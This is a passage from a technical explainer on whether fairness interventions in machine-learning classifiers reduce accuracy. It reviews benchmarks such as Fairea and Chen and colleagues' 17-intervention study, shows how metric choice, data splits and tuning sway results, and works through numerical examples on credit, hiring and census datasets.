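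The argument about labels is strong where the labels are suspect, as with arrests in COMPAS, but much weaker where they record a plain fact. In the commonly used Bank Marketing dataset, the task is to predict which clients of a Portuguese bank will take out a term deposit. Discrimination is unlikely to have falsified the record of who did. Yet fairness interventions did worse on this dataset than on any other in the large benchmark described below. Biased labels are a poor explanation for that result, so the trade-off cannot be a tautology everywhere.

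Cooper and Abrams also wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly modelled past discrimination to correct for it. Blum and Stangl, and Jiang and Nachum, had published models of biased labels two years earlier. A later attempt, *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), starts from an imagined world in which protected attributes such as race have no causal effect on the outcome. The researchers transform the data to approximate that world and report that fairness and predictive performance then go together, in simulations and on real data. As with Favier and colleagues' fair world, the finding matters only if one accepts that performance should be measured in the imagined world.

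### A minimum standard

Early comparisons of interventions had a more practical weakness, which is that they reported fairness gains and performance losses side by side, and the two are hard to weigh against each other. Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, collected 40 models from five problem domains, applied seven interventions to them and measured fairness and performance before and after. People had built and shared these models, which makes them more realistic than a researcher's quick baseline. However, some gains in fairness may be nothing more than lost performance, because a model that ignores its inputs treats all groups alike.

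Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a test in *Fairea*. They take the original model's predictions, pick 10% at random and replace each with the more common label in the dataset. They repeat this with 20%, and so on up to 100%, when everyone gets the same decision. They then plot accuracy against bias for these altered predictions, which gives a line. Any intervention worth using should lie above it.

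The bank from the first section shows how low this bar can be. Its model was 77% accurate and approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Half of all its borrowers repaid, so a blanket refusal would be right half the time. If the bank replaces a random share m of its decisions with refusals, then on average

gap in approval rates = 30 × (1 − m) points

accuracy = 77 − 27m percent

The bank has to replace two thirds of its decisions to reduce the gap to 10 points, and accuracy falls to 59%. The lower cut-off for group B reached the same gap with 75% accuracy, so it passes easily, but so would an intervention that lowered the bank's accuracy by 17 points.

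The test sorts results into five classes:

| Class | Performance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Falls |
| Good trade-off | Falls, but less than under random replacement | Falls |
| Poor trade-off | Falls more than under random replacement | Falls |
| Inverted trade-off | Rises | Rises |
| Lose-lose | Falls | Rises |

A "good trade-off" is therefore still a trade-off. Only a win-win result supports the claim that a fairness intervention can improve accuracy.

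Hort, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 widely studied interventions and found that 49% of the results were poor by this standard. In 34% of the results, accuracy fell and bias rose, and in another 15%, the intervention did worse than random replacement. The remaining 51% combines the win-win, good and inverted classes, so that figure is little guide to how often accuracy rose. In a later survey, Hort and colleagues found 308 publications that compared their intervention with a baseline. Of these, 254 used the original model and only 13 used a random baseline. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) also applied this standard to six interventions on four datasets.

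### Seventeen interventions on eight tasks

The most extensive of these benchmarks is *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023). They tested 17 interventions on eight tasks, each pairing a dataset with a protected attribute. Adult and COMPAS are each paired once with sex and once with race, German Credit once with sex and once with age, Bank Marketing with age, and a US survey of medical spending with race.

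For each task they trained seven unconstrained models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four small neural networks. Sixteen interventions could be applied to all eight tasks and one to only six, so the total was 16 × 8 × 7 + 1 × 6 × 7 = 938 applications. They ran every application 50 times, each time shuffling the data, training on 70% of it and testing on the rest.

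They scored the models on 11 performance measures. One is accuracy, and six are precision (the share of predictions of an outcome that are right), recall (the share of actual cases that the model finds) and F1 (which combines precision and recall), each calculated for both outcomes. Three more average these scores over the two outcomes, and the last is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises all four kinds of right and wrong decision.

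To decide whether an intervention had changed a score, they compared its 50 results with 50 from the unconstrained model using the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the results together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as big less than 5% of the time. They also divided each difference in averages by the standard deviation between runs, and called the effect large if the result was 0.8 or more.

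| Significant change after the intervention | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell | 66% |
| Performance fell, average of the 11 measures | 53% |
| Performance fell by a large amount, average of the 11 measures | 42% |
| Gap in demographic parity narrowed | 59% |
| Gap in equal opportunity narrowed | 52% |
| Gap in average odds narrowed | 50% |
| Gap in error rates narrowed | 24% |

Average odds combines the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Averaged over the four fairness measures, fairness improved in 46% of applications, less often than performance fell. The share of applications in which performance fell ranged from 42% to 66% depending on the performance measure, and was highest for accuracy.

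Chance cannot explain the roughly 5,500 falls in performance that Chen and colleagues found. They made 938 × 11 = 10,318 comparisons, and if no intervention had any effect, about 500 would still come out as significant.

The exact percentages depend on which measures and models are included. The first version of the study, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Software Fairness* (July 2022), used 12 performance measures and three types of model, without the neural networks. In that version, performance fell significantly in 42% to 75% of cases, depending on the measure, and fairness improved in about half.

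### How often performance rose

The text of the study reports how often performance fell significantly, but not how often it rose significantly. Accuracy did not fall significantly in 34% of applications, so it rose significantly in at most 34%, and probably in far fewer, because that 34% also includes every change too small to detect.

In the second half of the study, Chen and colleagues counted outcomes more directly by sorting individual runs into the five Fairea classes. They did this for 15 pairs of a fairness measure and a performance measure. They left out the gap in error rates because giving everyone the same decision doesn't close it when base rates differ.

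Reweighing had the best record. It was win-win in 27% of runs (23% to 34% across the pairs of measures), a good trade-off in 50%, and lose-lose in 12%. The remaining 11% were either poor or inverted, so performance rose in between 27% and 38% of runs.

These rises are not significant, because the count compares single runs with an average. If an intervention did nothing, about half of its runs would still beat the unconstrained model's average performance by chance, depending on how the data were split, and about half would show less bias than average. If the two outcomes were independent, about a quarter of the runs would be win-win and another quarter lose-lose.

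Reweighing clearly had an effect, since bias fell in at least 77% of its runs. But among the runs in which bias fell, performance rose in only about a third, less than the half expected by chance, so reweighing probably lowered performance slightly in most runs. The losses were often too small to detect. Reweighing lowered performance significantly in only 27% of comparisons, the smallest share of any intervention. Chen and colleagues say this is because reweighing leaves features and labels unchanged and so adds no noise to them.

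The study's abstract highlights that both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of cases, but by the same reasoning, interventions with no effect would produce about the same figure. The evidence of harm is much clearer for particular interventions. One version of calibrated equalized odds, which changes some of a finished model's decisions at random, made both worse in 68% of runs.

Some of the lose-lose results also come from scoring an intervention on a fairness metric it was not designed to improve. Reject option classification changes the model's least certain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The version designed to improve demographic parity was lose-lose in 1.3% of runs when the researchers measured demographic parity and accuracy, and in 22.6% when they measured average odds and accuracy.

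Interventions that take performance into account generally preserved it better. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training cases and then tunes the model for fairness and performance together, had the best average rank for accuracy. Learning Fair Representations, which replaces people's features with new ones that hide their group, improved fairness in 71% of comparisons, more than any other intervention, but caused a large fall in performance in 89%.

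*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) criticised reweighing and several other methods for lowering accuracy and F1 as a side effect, and presented Fair-SMOTE as a better alternative. Fair-SMOTE creates artificial cases until every combination of group and outcome is equally common. In independent tests, Chen and colleagues found that it was among the interventions that lowered performance most often, while reweighing lowered it least often.

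Results also varied by model and task. With random forests, 27% of runs were good trade-offs, compared with 39% for logistic regression, and a larger share were inverted, meaning that performance and bias both rose. Those gains in performance don't support the claim that fairness and accuracy go together.

Among the datasets, COMPAS gave the best trade-offs and Bank Marketing the worst. Chen and colleagues explain this by the balance of outcomes, which is close to even in COMPAS, whereas 87% of the bank's clients share one label. But the balance also changes the test. Predicting the majority label for everyone loses 12.5 points compared with a model that is 67% accurate on COMPAS, but only 2.7 compared with one that is 90% accurate on Bank Marketing. An intervention that closed the gap completely but lowered accuracy by four points would be a good trade-off on COMPAS and a poor one on Bank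 Marketing.

### What a count of scenarios can show

The benchmark gives engineers reason to expect some loss of accuracy if they use one of these interventions off the shelf and their model will be judged on recorded labels. It doesn't give the probability of a loss in a new application, because the scenarios are not a random sample. The 17 interventions include only 12 distinct methods, three of which appear in two or three versions each. Three datasets supply six of the eight tasks, and one task relies on the faulty record of sex in German Credit.

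*Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) argues more broadly against using one uniform test to find the best intervention, partly because fairness measures vary between training runs. Chen and colleagues' results also support this argument. An intervention called Optimized Pre-processing gave the best result in 77% of the comparisons on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but in none on Adult or German Credit. *Fairness on a budget* extends this kind of work to 5,940 experiments, examining fairness gains separately by model, attribute and dataset and weighing them against the loss in performance. This breakdown is more useful for a particular application than a single total.

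A count also doesn't show how big the changes were. Chen and colleagues define a large effect relative to the variation between runs. If accuracy on a big dataset varies by a quarter of a point between splits, a fall of 0.2 points counts as large. On German Credit, where the accuracy of Han and colleagues' ordinary model varied by two points, a fall has to reach 1.6 points to count as large. Many of the "large" falls could be too small to matter to a lender.

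A high share of falls in accuracy also doesn't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. If exactly one of the 17 interventions raised accuracy on every task and the others never did, accuracy would rise in only 6% of scenarios, but an engineer who tried all 17 could get a gain on every task. That gain might not last on new data, because picking the best of 17 results partly selects for luck.

The models in the comparison are also dated. Chen and colleagues used a standard software library's default settings for the three traditional models and included no boosted trees. Stronger comparison models would probably turn some of the ties into losses, as TabPFNv2.5 did in the 2026 study of tabular foundation models.

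The most serious limitation is the one Cooper and Abrams identified. Chen and colleagues trained and tested on the same recorded labels, which may be biased. In the previous section's example of a thousand applicants with biased labels, imposing equal opportunity produced the best possible rule but lowered recorded accuracy by two points. With 300 test cases per run, accuracy would vary by about two points between runs, so the drop would count as large and statistically significant in the benchmark.

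The fairness scores can mislead in the same way:

| Gap in error rates between the groups | Unconstrained model | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| On the recorded labels | 5 points | 15 points |
| On the true labels | 30 points | 0 points |

By this measure, the intervention would appear to have made the model less fair and less accurate, even though it had removed the gap entirely. The gap in error rates also improved least often of the measures in the benchmark, in 24% of applications. Biased labels could have contributed to that, but the figure would be the same if the labels were sound and the interventions had traded one kind of equality for another.

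Doubts about the labels are not evidence that the recorded drops in accuracy are really gains. Testing more interventions on the same datasets cannot show which drops are real, because every test measures accuracy against the same labels. Finding out requires a second, fairer set of labels for the same people.

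## How the accuracy measure, the fairness definition and the data split change the result

Whether an intervention appears to help can depend on the performance measure, even when the predictions and recorded labels are the same. This is why the share of cases in which performance fell varied so much between measures in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

### The same decisions under four measures

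Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants for a job, 500 from each of two groups, and 100 of them are suitable. An unconstrained model accepts 60% of the suitable applicants in group A but 30% in group B. To satisfy equal opportunity, the employer lowers the cut-off for group B and accepts 40 more of its members, of whom 12 are suitable and 28 are not.

| | Unconstrained model | Lower cut-off for group B |
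|---|---|---|
| Group A, suitable applicants accepted | 36 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Group A, unsuitable applicants accepted | 14 of 440 | 14 of 440 |
| Group B, suitable applicants accepted | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Group B, unsuitable applicants accepted | 8 of 460 | 36 of 460 |
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.8% | 77.2% |
| F1 | 56.5% | 57.1% |

Accuracy falls by 1.6 points because the change adds 28 mistakes and corrects only 12. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of positive cases the model accepts and the share of negative cases it refuses:

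balanced accuracy = ½ · [P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) + P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0)]

Balanced accuracy gives the 100 suitable applicants together the same weight as the 900 unsuitable ones, so accepting one more suitable person makes up for nine wrong acceptances. A model that rejects everyone would have 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

F1 ignores correct refusals. If TP is the number of correct acceptances, FP the number of wrong acceptances and FN the number of wrong refusals, then

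F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Accepting more people improves each measure under a different condition. Accuracy rises if more than half of the extra people are suitable. Balanced accuracy rises if the suitable share is above the base rate, which is 10% here. F1 rises if that share is above half the current F1, which makes the threshold 28% here. Of the 40 extra people, 30% were suitable, so accuracy fell, balanced accuracy rose and F1 barely rose.

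The gain in balanced accuracy did not come from treating the groups more equally. If the employer had instead accepted 40 more people from group A, with the same mix of suitable and unsuitable applicants, all three measures would have changed by the same amounts, but the gap between the groups' acceptance rates for suitable applicants would have grown from 30 points to 50. Balanced accuracy is highest when the cut-off on predicted probability equals the base rate (the share of cases that are positive), which is far below one half when positives are rare. Any intervention that accepts more people can therefore raise balanced accuracy on datasets such as Adult, where 75% of cases are negative, and Bank Marketing, where 87% are. A like-for-like comparison would also choose the unconstrained model's cut-off to maximise balanced accuracy.

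The fourth common measure, AUROC, uses the model's scores and no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. Moving group B's cut-off does not change any scores, so AUROC would stay the same.

The result also depends on the fairness measure. The lower cut-off eliminates the gap in equal opportunity but widens the gap in false positive rates from 1.4 points to 4.6. Depending on the measures chosen, a researcher could therefore report that this change improved or reduced performance, and that it increased or reduced fairness.

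### What demographic parity costs a perfect predictor

Demographic parity capped the accuracy of the bank in the first section at 90%. The general formula is short. Let the two groups make up shares w_A and w_B of the population, with base rates b_A and b_B, where b_A is higher. Demographic parity means accepting the same fraction q of each group. Even a model that knows every outcome must then wrongly refuse at least b_A − q of group A and wrongly accept at least q − b_B of group B, for any q between the two base rates. Its error is at least

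w_A · (b_A − q) + w_B · (q − b_B)

Raising q by one point reduces errors in group A by w_A points and adds w_B points in group B. The best choice is therefore to set q at the larger group's base rate, so that only the smaller group has errors:

lowest possible error = min(w_A, w_B) · (b_A − b_B)

Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, give a version for any number of groups and outcomes.

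In the version of the Adult dataset used in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019), 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, and women make up 32.7% of the people. If a perfect predictor had to predict high incomes at the same rate for men and women, it would therefore lose at least 0.327 × 19.7 = 6.4 percentage points of accuracy, leaving it at most 93.6% accurate. To keep the loss that small, it would have to wrongly predict a high income for nearly a fifth of women. Lowering the men's rate to match the women's would reduce accuracy by 13.3 points, because there are about twice as many men.

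Zhao and Gordon proved a related limit. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, regardless of the groups' sizes. On Adult that difference is 19.7 points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 9.85% or more. If that group is a small minority, overall accuracy will hardly reflect its errors.

Both results limit how accurate a model can be, but they don't predict how much accuracy a real model will lose. Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network on the Adult dataset with adversarial debiasing. In this method, a second network is trained to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation, and the first network is penalised when the prediction is correct.

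| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.3% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 83.8% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 points |

Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points while the gap shrank from 18.9 points to 3.2. A real model loses less accuracy than a perfect one because many of its predictions are uncertain. Reversing its decision about someone with a 45% chance of a high income loses a tenth of a correct decision on average, whereas each reversal of a perfect predictor's decision loses a whole one. The heaviest penalty lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further, so that loss probably has more to do with the training method than with demographic parity.

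When outcomes are uncertain, the difference in base rates is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost under demographic parity. Xian and colleagues point out that the loss can be zero even when chances of success are distributed differently in the two groups, and above zero when the base rates are equal. In two groups of equal size, for example, half of each group might have a 10% chance of success, and the other half a 90% chance in group A and a 70% chance in group B. The base rates would be 50% and 40%, but the most accurate rule would accept half of each group, so demographic parity would not reduce accuracy. If the model could predict every outcome correctly, parity would reduce accuracy by five percentage points.

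Suppose instead that three quarters of group B have a 60% chance and the rest have a 20% chance. Both base rates are 50%, but the most accurate rule accepts half of group A and three quarters of group B. Requiring parity then lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

### Why equalized odds can point the other way

Equalized odds, by contrast, always allows the perfect predictor, and Hardt and colleagues add that the criterion gets easier to meet as a predictor becomes more accurate.

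On the Adult dataset, equalized odds and demographic parity can lead to different conclusions about the same improvement in accuracy. A model that predicts a low income for everyone satisfies both definitions and is about 75% accurate. A perfect predictor would still satisfy equalized odds but would have a demographic parity gap of 19.7 percentage points. Better features or more data could likewise narrow the gap in error rates between groups while widening the gap in positive predictions. A claim that accuracy and fairness rose together is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which fairness definition was used.

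In line with this, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) found that fairness measures mostly fell into two clusters, one based on rates of positive predictions and one on error rates. The error-rate measures also correlated with accuracy, so Friedler and colleagues suggest that the fairness-accuracy trade-off mainly concerns the measures based on positive predictions. However, they illustrated these correlations with only two combinations of dataset and algorithm, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Imperfect models can also lose accuracy under equalized odds, an error-rate measure, as the bank's did when it lowered the cut-off for group B.

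### Scores, decisions and finer groups

An intervention can look harmful or harmless depending on whether the model outputs scores or yes-or-no decisions. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten interventions on the five census tasks of Ding and colleagues and on a school dataset with two sets of labels. It gave the most detailed results for the public-coverage task, which uses data on 1.14 million people to predict who has public health insurance. The unconstrained neural network had an AUROC of 81.2% and an accuracy of 78.8%, averaged over five runs with different data splits.

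With group thresholds, AUROC dropped to 68–70%. But when Defrance and colleagues measured accuracy on yes-or-no decisions, the same method scored 78.8–78.9% with two groups, as good as the unconstrained model. With finer groups, its accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, under the strictest fairness limit.

They explain that this method is designed to produce decisions, not scores. A yes-or-no output cannot rank two accepted people or two refused people. AUROC counts those pairs as ties, which makes it equal to the balanced accuracy of the decisions. The drop of 11 to 13 points therefore seems to come mostly from discarding the scores. It appears even when the fairness limit is no stricter than what the unconstrained model already achieves, so the limit cannot be the main cause.

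Other interventions show the reverse pattern. One penalty that works on the scores kept the AUROC at 81.2% under every limit the researchers tried, but on yes-or-no decisions it failed to meet the stricter limits for finer groups. Only group thresholds and exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of models on reweighted data, met the strictest limits. Under those limits, group thresholds were 77.5% to 78.3% accurate, and exponentiated gradient was 49.6% to 72.3% accurate. A lender that automates its decisions should look at the results for decisions, while one that gives scores to loan officers should look at the results for scores.

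The number of groups also changes how unfair a model appears. Defrance and colleagues compare each group's rate with the overall rate and report the largest relative difference. The bank in the first section approved 45% of all borrowers and 60% of group A, so its violation of demographic parity is 60/45 − 1 = 0.33. For the unconstrained model on public coverage, the violations measured on scores were:

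| Grouping | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, advantaged and disadvantaged | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| Sex, age and race, each considered separately | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Every combination of sex, age and race | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The model is the same in every row, but its violation of demographic parity is ten times as large in the last row as in the first. A group's rate is an average over its subgroups, so some subgroup must be at least as far from the overall rate as the group is, and often one is much further. Small subgroups also have noisier rates, and taking the largest of many noisy differences exaggerates unfairness on small datasets.

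A coarse grouping can make it seem that a fairness constraint doesn't reduce accuracy. If the unconstrained model already meets the limit for two broad groups, the constraint changes nothing and accuracy doesn't fall. The same limit applied to every combination of sex, age and race might reduce accuracy considerably.

### When a small gain is noise

Friedler and colleagues tested interventions on five datasets, randomly splitting each one ten times into two thirds for training and one third for testing. Both accuracy and fairness varied widely between splits, even for a single algorithm. On Adult, the method of Zafar and colleagues may have offered the best balance between accuracy and fairness for women and men, but its fairness varied so much that the researchers doubted whether it was a good choice. They advise against relying on a single split.

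They also found that preparing the data differently could change the result. When they combined one intervention with a support vector machine, accuracy was consistently higher if the data recorded race as "white" or "not white" than if it kept more categories.

Their smallest dataset covers 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam. A third of them is about 39 people, so a single changed prediction moves accuracy by more than 2.5 points. Chance matters on larger datasets too. Suppose the constrained model is right and the unconstrained model wrong on b test cases, and the opposite is true on c cases. With n test cases in total,

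difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

Even if the two models are equally accurate, this difference varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(b + c) / n. If a German Credit test set has 300 people and the models disagree about 30 of them, the standard deviation is √30 / 300, or 1.8 percentage points. A one-point gain is a difference of three people and could easily be luck. At the same rate of disagreement, a test set needs about 4,000 people before a one-point gain is twice the standard deviation.

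The more interventions a study tries, the more likely it is that one will appear to raise accuracy by chance. If the measured effects of ten useless interventions varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the best would appear to raise accuracy by about 2.8 points on average. Repeating the experiment on many splits helps, but all splits of German Credit reuse the same 1,000 people, so they are not independent samples of borrowers.

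### Different models from the same data

The calculation above treats the two models as fixed. Training adds more variation, because a slight change in the training data can change a model's decisions about the same people. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this by training 101 models, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the same training data. They repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data into training and test sets.

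For each person in the test set, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of these models agree. If B₀ models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", out of B in total,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all 101 models agree and just under 0.5 when they split 51 to 50, in which case the prediction depends entirely on which model is used. With random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of the people in the test set had a self-consistency of about 0.5. Roughly half were below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of about 82 to 19.

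The measured unfairness also varied. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants averaged 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A researcher who trains one model before an intervention and one after it could easily see the gap halve or double by chance. After accounting for this variation, Cooper and colleagues found that most of the common benchmarks were close to fair before any intervention. They found the same on US mortgage data, with 244,107 applications from New York and 576,978 from Texas, so small datasets cannot be the whole explanation. Adult was one of two exceptions, with a gap in false negative rates of 6.3 points and a standard deviation of only 0.3.

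If the gap in error rates is already close to zero, a constraint on that gap hardly restricts the model, so accuracy would stay about the same even if fairness constraints generally reduce it. Some reports that accuracy "did not fall" may therefore come from datasets with little unfairness to remove.

Cooper and colleagues report little evidence of a fairness-accuracy trade-off. They combined many models by majority vote and declined to predict when self-consistency was below 0.75. On the Adult dataset, this reduced the error rate from 17% to 8% and the gap in false negative rates from 6.3 percentage points to 4.1. But the 8% applies only to people for whom the combined model made a prediction. Among the rest, the error rate was close to 40%. A second version, which averaged groups of models first and abstained less often, had an error rate of 14%.

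Averaging many models can improve accuracy, but most of the larger gain on Adult probably comes from leaving out the hardest cases. The experiment also imposed no fairness constraint and examined gaps in error rates, so it is weak evidence about demographic parity. Enforcing demographic parity can reduce accuracy even when error rates are equal.

### The choice of datasets

Simson and colleagues used FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets, to test how much results depend on the dataset. By choosing different protected attributes, they turned these into 136 scenarios. They ran seven interventions and an unconstrained logistic regression on five random splits of each scenario, which produced 5,440 models. Many interventions changed balanced accuracy, F1 or the fairness measures by no more than 0.01. Among the larger changes, better fairness often came with worse performance.

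These results don't show how often ordinary accuracy fell, because the researchers did not measure it. Part of the change may also have come from switching models, since the comparison model is always a logistic regression, while adversarial debiasing trains its own neural network.

None of the seven interventions was best everywhere. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three interventions never came first on either equalized odds or demographic parity. Across all 44 datasets, each intervention came first on equalized odds at least once. A researcher who tested only the three usual datasets could wrongly conclude that those three interventions are never the best choice.

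The researchers also assembled 22 scenarios in which the interventions had different effects, adding each one only if its pattern of changes correlated negatively, on average, with those already chosen. Interventions that did comparatively well in some scenarios therefore tended to do comparatively badly in others. Two studies that each picked five of these scenarios could rank the same interventions in nearly opposite order.

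To find out which features of a dataset matter, Simson and colleagues trained further models to predict how well each intervention would work. For equalized odds, one feature, how easily a person's group can be predicted from the other data, was influential for all seven interventions. Differences in base rates were critical for some interventions and almost irrelevant for others.

The collection is less varied than you would expect from 44 datasets. It includes four versions of German Credit, four of Bank Marketing and two sizes of each of the five census tasks, and about 60% of the datasets come from the United States.

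## Gains found by tuning, and whether they survive a strong comparison model

How thoroughly researchers tune each model can change a result as much as the choice of dataset. Before training, they choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of a neural network, how fast it learns and, for a fairness method, the weight λ of the penalty. Tuning means trying many combinations of these settings and keeping the one that does best on data held back from training. It can raise the accuracy of any model, so when a tuned fair model beats an unconstrained one, the gain may come from the penalty or from the tuning.

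### Penalties as a guard against overfitting

An unfairness penalty can reduce overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data, by discouraging differences in how the model treats two groups when little evidence supports those differences.

Suppose a lender has records of 25 borrowers from group B with a certain profile. The true repayment rate for such people is 58%, so approving them is the right decision. But in about one in five samples of this size, fewer than half will have repaid, and a model that relies on the sample alone will refuse everyone in group B with that profile. If the lender also has records of thousands of group A borrowers with the same profile, 62% of whom repaid, a penalty that pulls the two groups' scores together can raise group B's estimate above one half and correct the mistake.

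With 2,500 borrowers from group B, the lender would almost never draw the wrong conclusion from the sample, so the penalty would have nothing to correct. If only 45% of group B repaid in the long run, the penalty could turn a correct refusal into a wrong approval by pulling their score towards 62%. The penalty helps most when data are scarce and the groups really are alike.

Engineers can also reduce overfitting with dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training, or with a penalty on large parameters. An unfairness penalty deserves credit for higher accuracy only if adding it to these methods raises accuracy further.

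### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two models can make the same number of errors but on different people. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, and the Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is within some tolerance ε of the best model's. *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* (Islam, Pan and Foulds, 2021) illustrates the effect with two straight lines that each separate positive from negative cases with two errors. The first line makes both errors in the same group, and the second makes one in each group. A lender who switched from the first to the second would spread the errors more evenly without making more.

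Models with similar accuracy often give different predictions for many people, which leaves room for such a choice. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh and colleagues compared ordinary models with similar accuracy and found that the prediction depended on the model used for 17% of people in Adult, 55% in German Credit and 93% in COMPAS.

Allowing a small loss of accuracy leaves much more room to change acceptance rates. With 1,000 applicants, a tolerance of one percentage point allows 10 fewer correct decisions. Accepting rather than rejecting someone with a 45% chance of success reduces the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.1, so the tolerance is enough to accept 100 more such applicants. If all of them come from a group of 500, that group's acceptance rate rises by 20 percentage points.

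In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied the largest possible Rashomon set, which includes every way of assigning decisions to a given number of people whose accuracy is within ε of the Bayes-optimal classifier's. They found that the fairest model in the set is much fairer than one picked at random. This fits the arithmetic above, because random reversals would affect both groups and go in both directions.

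Dai and colleagues also proved that, on large datasets, the average model in the set loses as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. A company that accepts a loss of up to one point should expect to lose about one point, so a model described as equally accurate can be slightly less accurate. Ordinary training may also be unable to find some models in the set, because they allow any pattern of decisions, however irregular. They cite other work which found that the search for a fairer model is computationally hard in general and that a fairer model may not stay fairer on new data.

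The search for less discriminatory models matters in US law, where a company can be liable for a disparity between groups if a plaintiff shows that such a model would serve the business equally well. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), people who search for these models usually want better group fairness without losing accuracy, but in practice they may have to accept a small loss. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) tuned models for both fairness and performance on a bank's account-fraud data and three research datasets. Compared with tuning that ignored fairness, fairness scores rose 111% on average and performance fell 6%, with no extra computation for training.

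### "Fairness for free" on four datasets

Choosing among equally accurate models can explain why accuracy did not fall, but a rise needs another explanation, such as less overfitting. Islam and colleagues looked for both effects in neural networks trained on COMPAS, Adult, Bank Marketing and Heritage Health. Heritage Health covers 171,070 patients, and the task is to predict whether an index of their risk of death is above zero.

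The researchers split each dataset into a training set, a development set for choosing hyperparameters, and a test set. They trained 96 unconstrained networks, one for each combination of six hyperparameters, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the development set.

They then tried two fairness methods. One was adversarial debiasing, which Zhao and Gordon had also used. The other was a penalty on differential fairness, which compares every combination of protected attributes, such as Black women and white men. A model satisfies it at level ε if, for every prediction y and every pair of groups g and h,

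e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | G = g) / P(Ŷ = y | G = h) ≤ e^ε

At ε = 0 all groups receive each prediction at the same rate, and the penalty grows with ε.

For each method, they combined 10 values of λ with the same 96 settings, which made 960 networks. Among the networks that were at least as accurate as the unconstrained model on the development set, they kept the fairest. Adversarial debiasing gave these results on the test sets:

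| Dataset | Test cases (approx.) | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, adversarial debiasing | Change in demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1,440 | 68.8% | 69.4% | Race: 14.5 to 2.6 points |
| Adult | 16,280 | 85.4% | 85.6% | Sex: 18.4 to 14.9 points |
| Heritage Health | 17,110 | 86.0% | 86.4% | Age: 39.7 to 38.9 points |
| Bank Marketing | 8,240 | 89.7% | 89.7% | Age: 1.0 to 0.8 points |

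With the differential fairness penalty, accuracy rose to 86.3% on Heritage Health and stayed the same on the other three datasets. Across both methods, accuracy rose in four of the eight comparisons and stayed the same in the other four.

The fairness gains varied widely across datasets. COMPAS was the only one where a large gap almost closed while accuracy rose. The gap between age groups hardly changed on Heritage Health, and Bank Marketing had little gap to remove. AUROC fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points on the three datasets where accuracy rose. If adversarial debiasing had made the networks better at prediction in general, AUROC should have risen too.

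Islam and colleagues attribute the result on COMPAS partly to overfitting, because the unconstrained model's accuracy fell more between the training and development sets on COMPAS than on Adult. To test this, they trained networks with more and more layers on COMPAS, with dropout and the penalty on large parameters switched off. As the networks grew, the unconstrained model became more accurate than the fair ones on the training data, but it was less accurate on the test data at every size.

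This is good evidence that a fairness method can reduce overfitting in a network that has no other protection against it. It doesn't show whether the method would help a network that already uses dropout, which engineers would normally try first.

### What a bigger search can do by itself

Each fairness method had 960 configurations, and the unconstrained model had 96. If the fairness methods had no effect on accuracy, so that all the networks' development scores varied in the same way, each fair network would have a 1 in 97 chance of beating all 96 unconstrained ones. About 10 of each method's 960 would do so, and the researchers could pick the fairest of them.

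A separate test set removes much of the luck in that choice. If the chosen network did best on the development set only by luck, it would on average be about as accurate on the test set as the unconstrained model, which is what Islam and colleagues found in half of their comparisons. Luck of that kind would not consistently raise test accuracy. But some of the 960 networks may have been better for reasons unrelated to fairness, and a search over 960 unconstrained networks might have found equally good ones.

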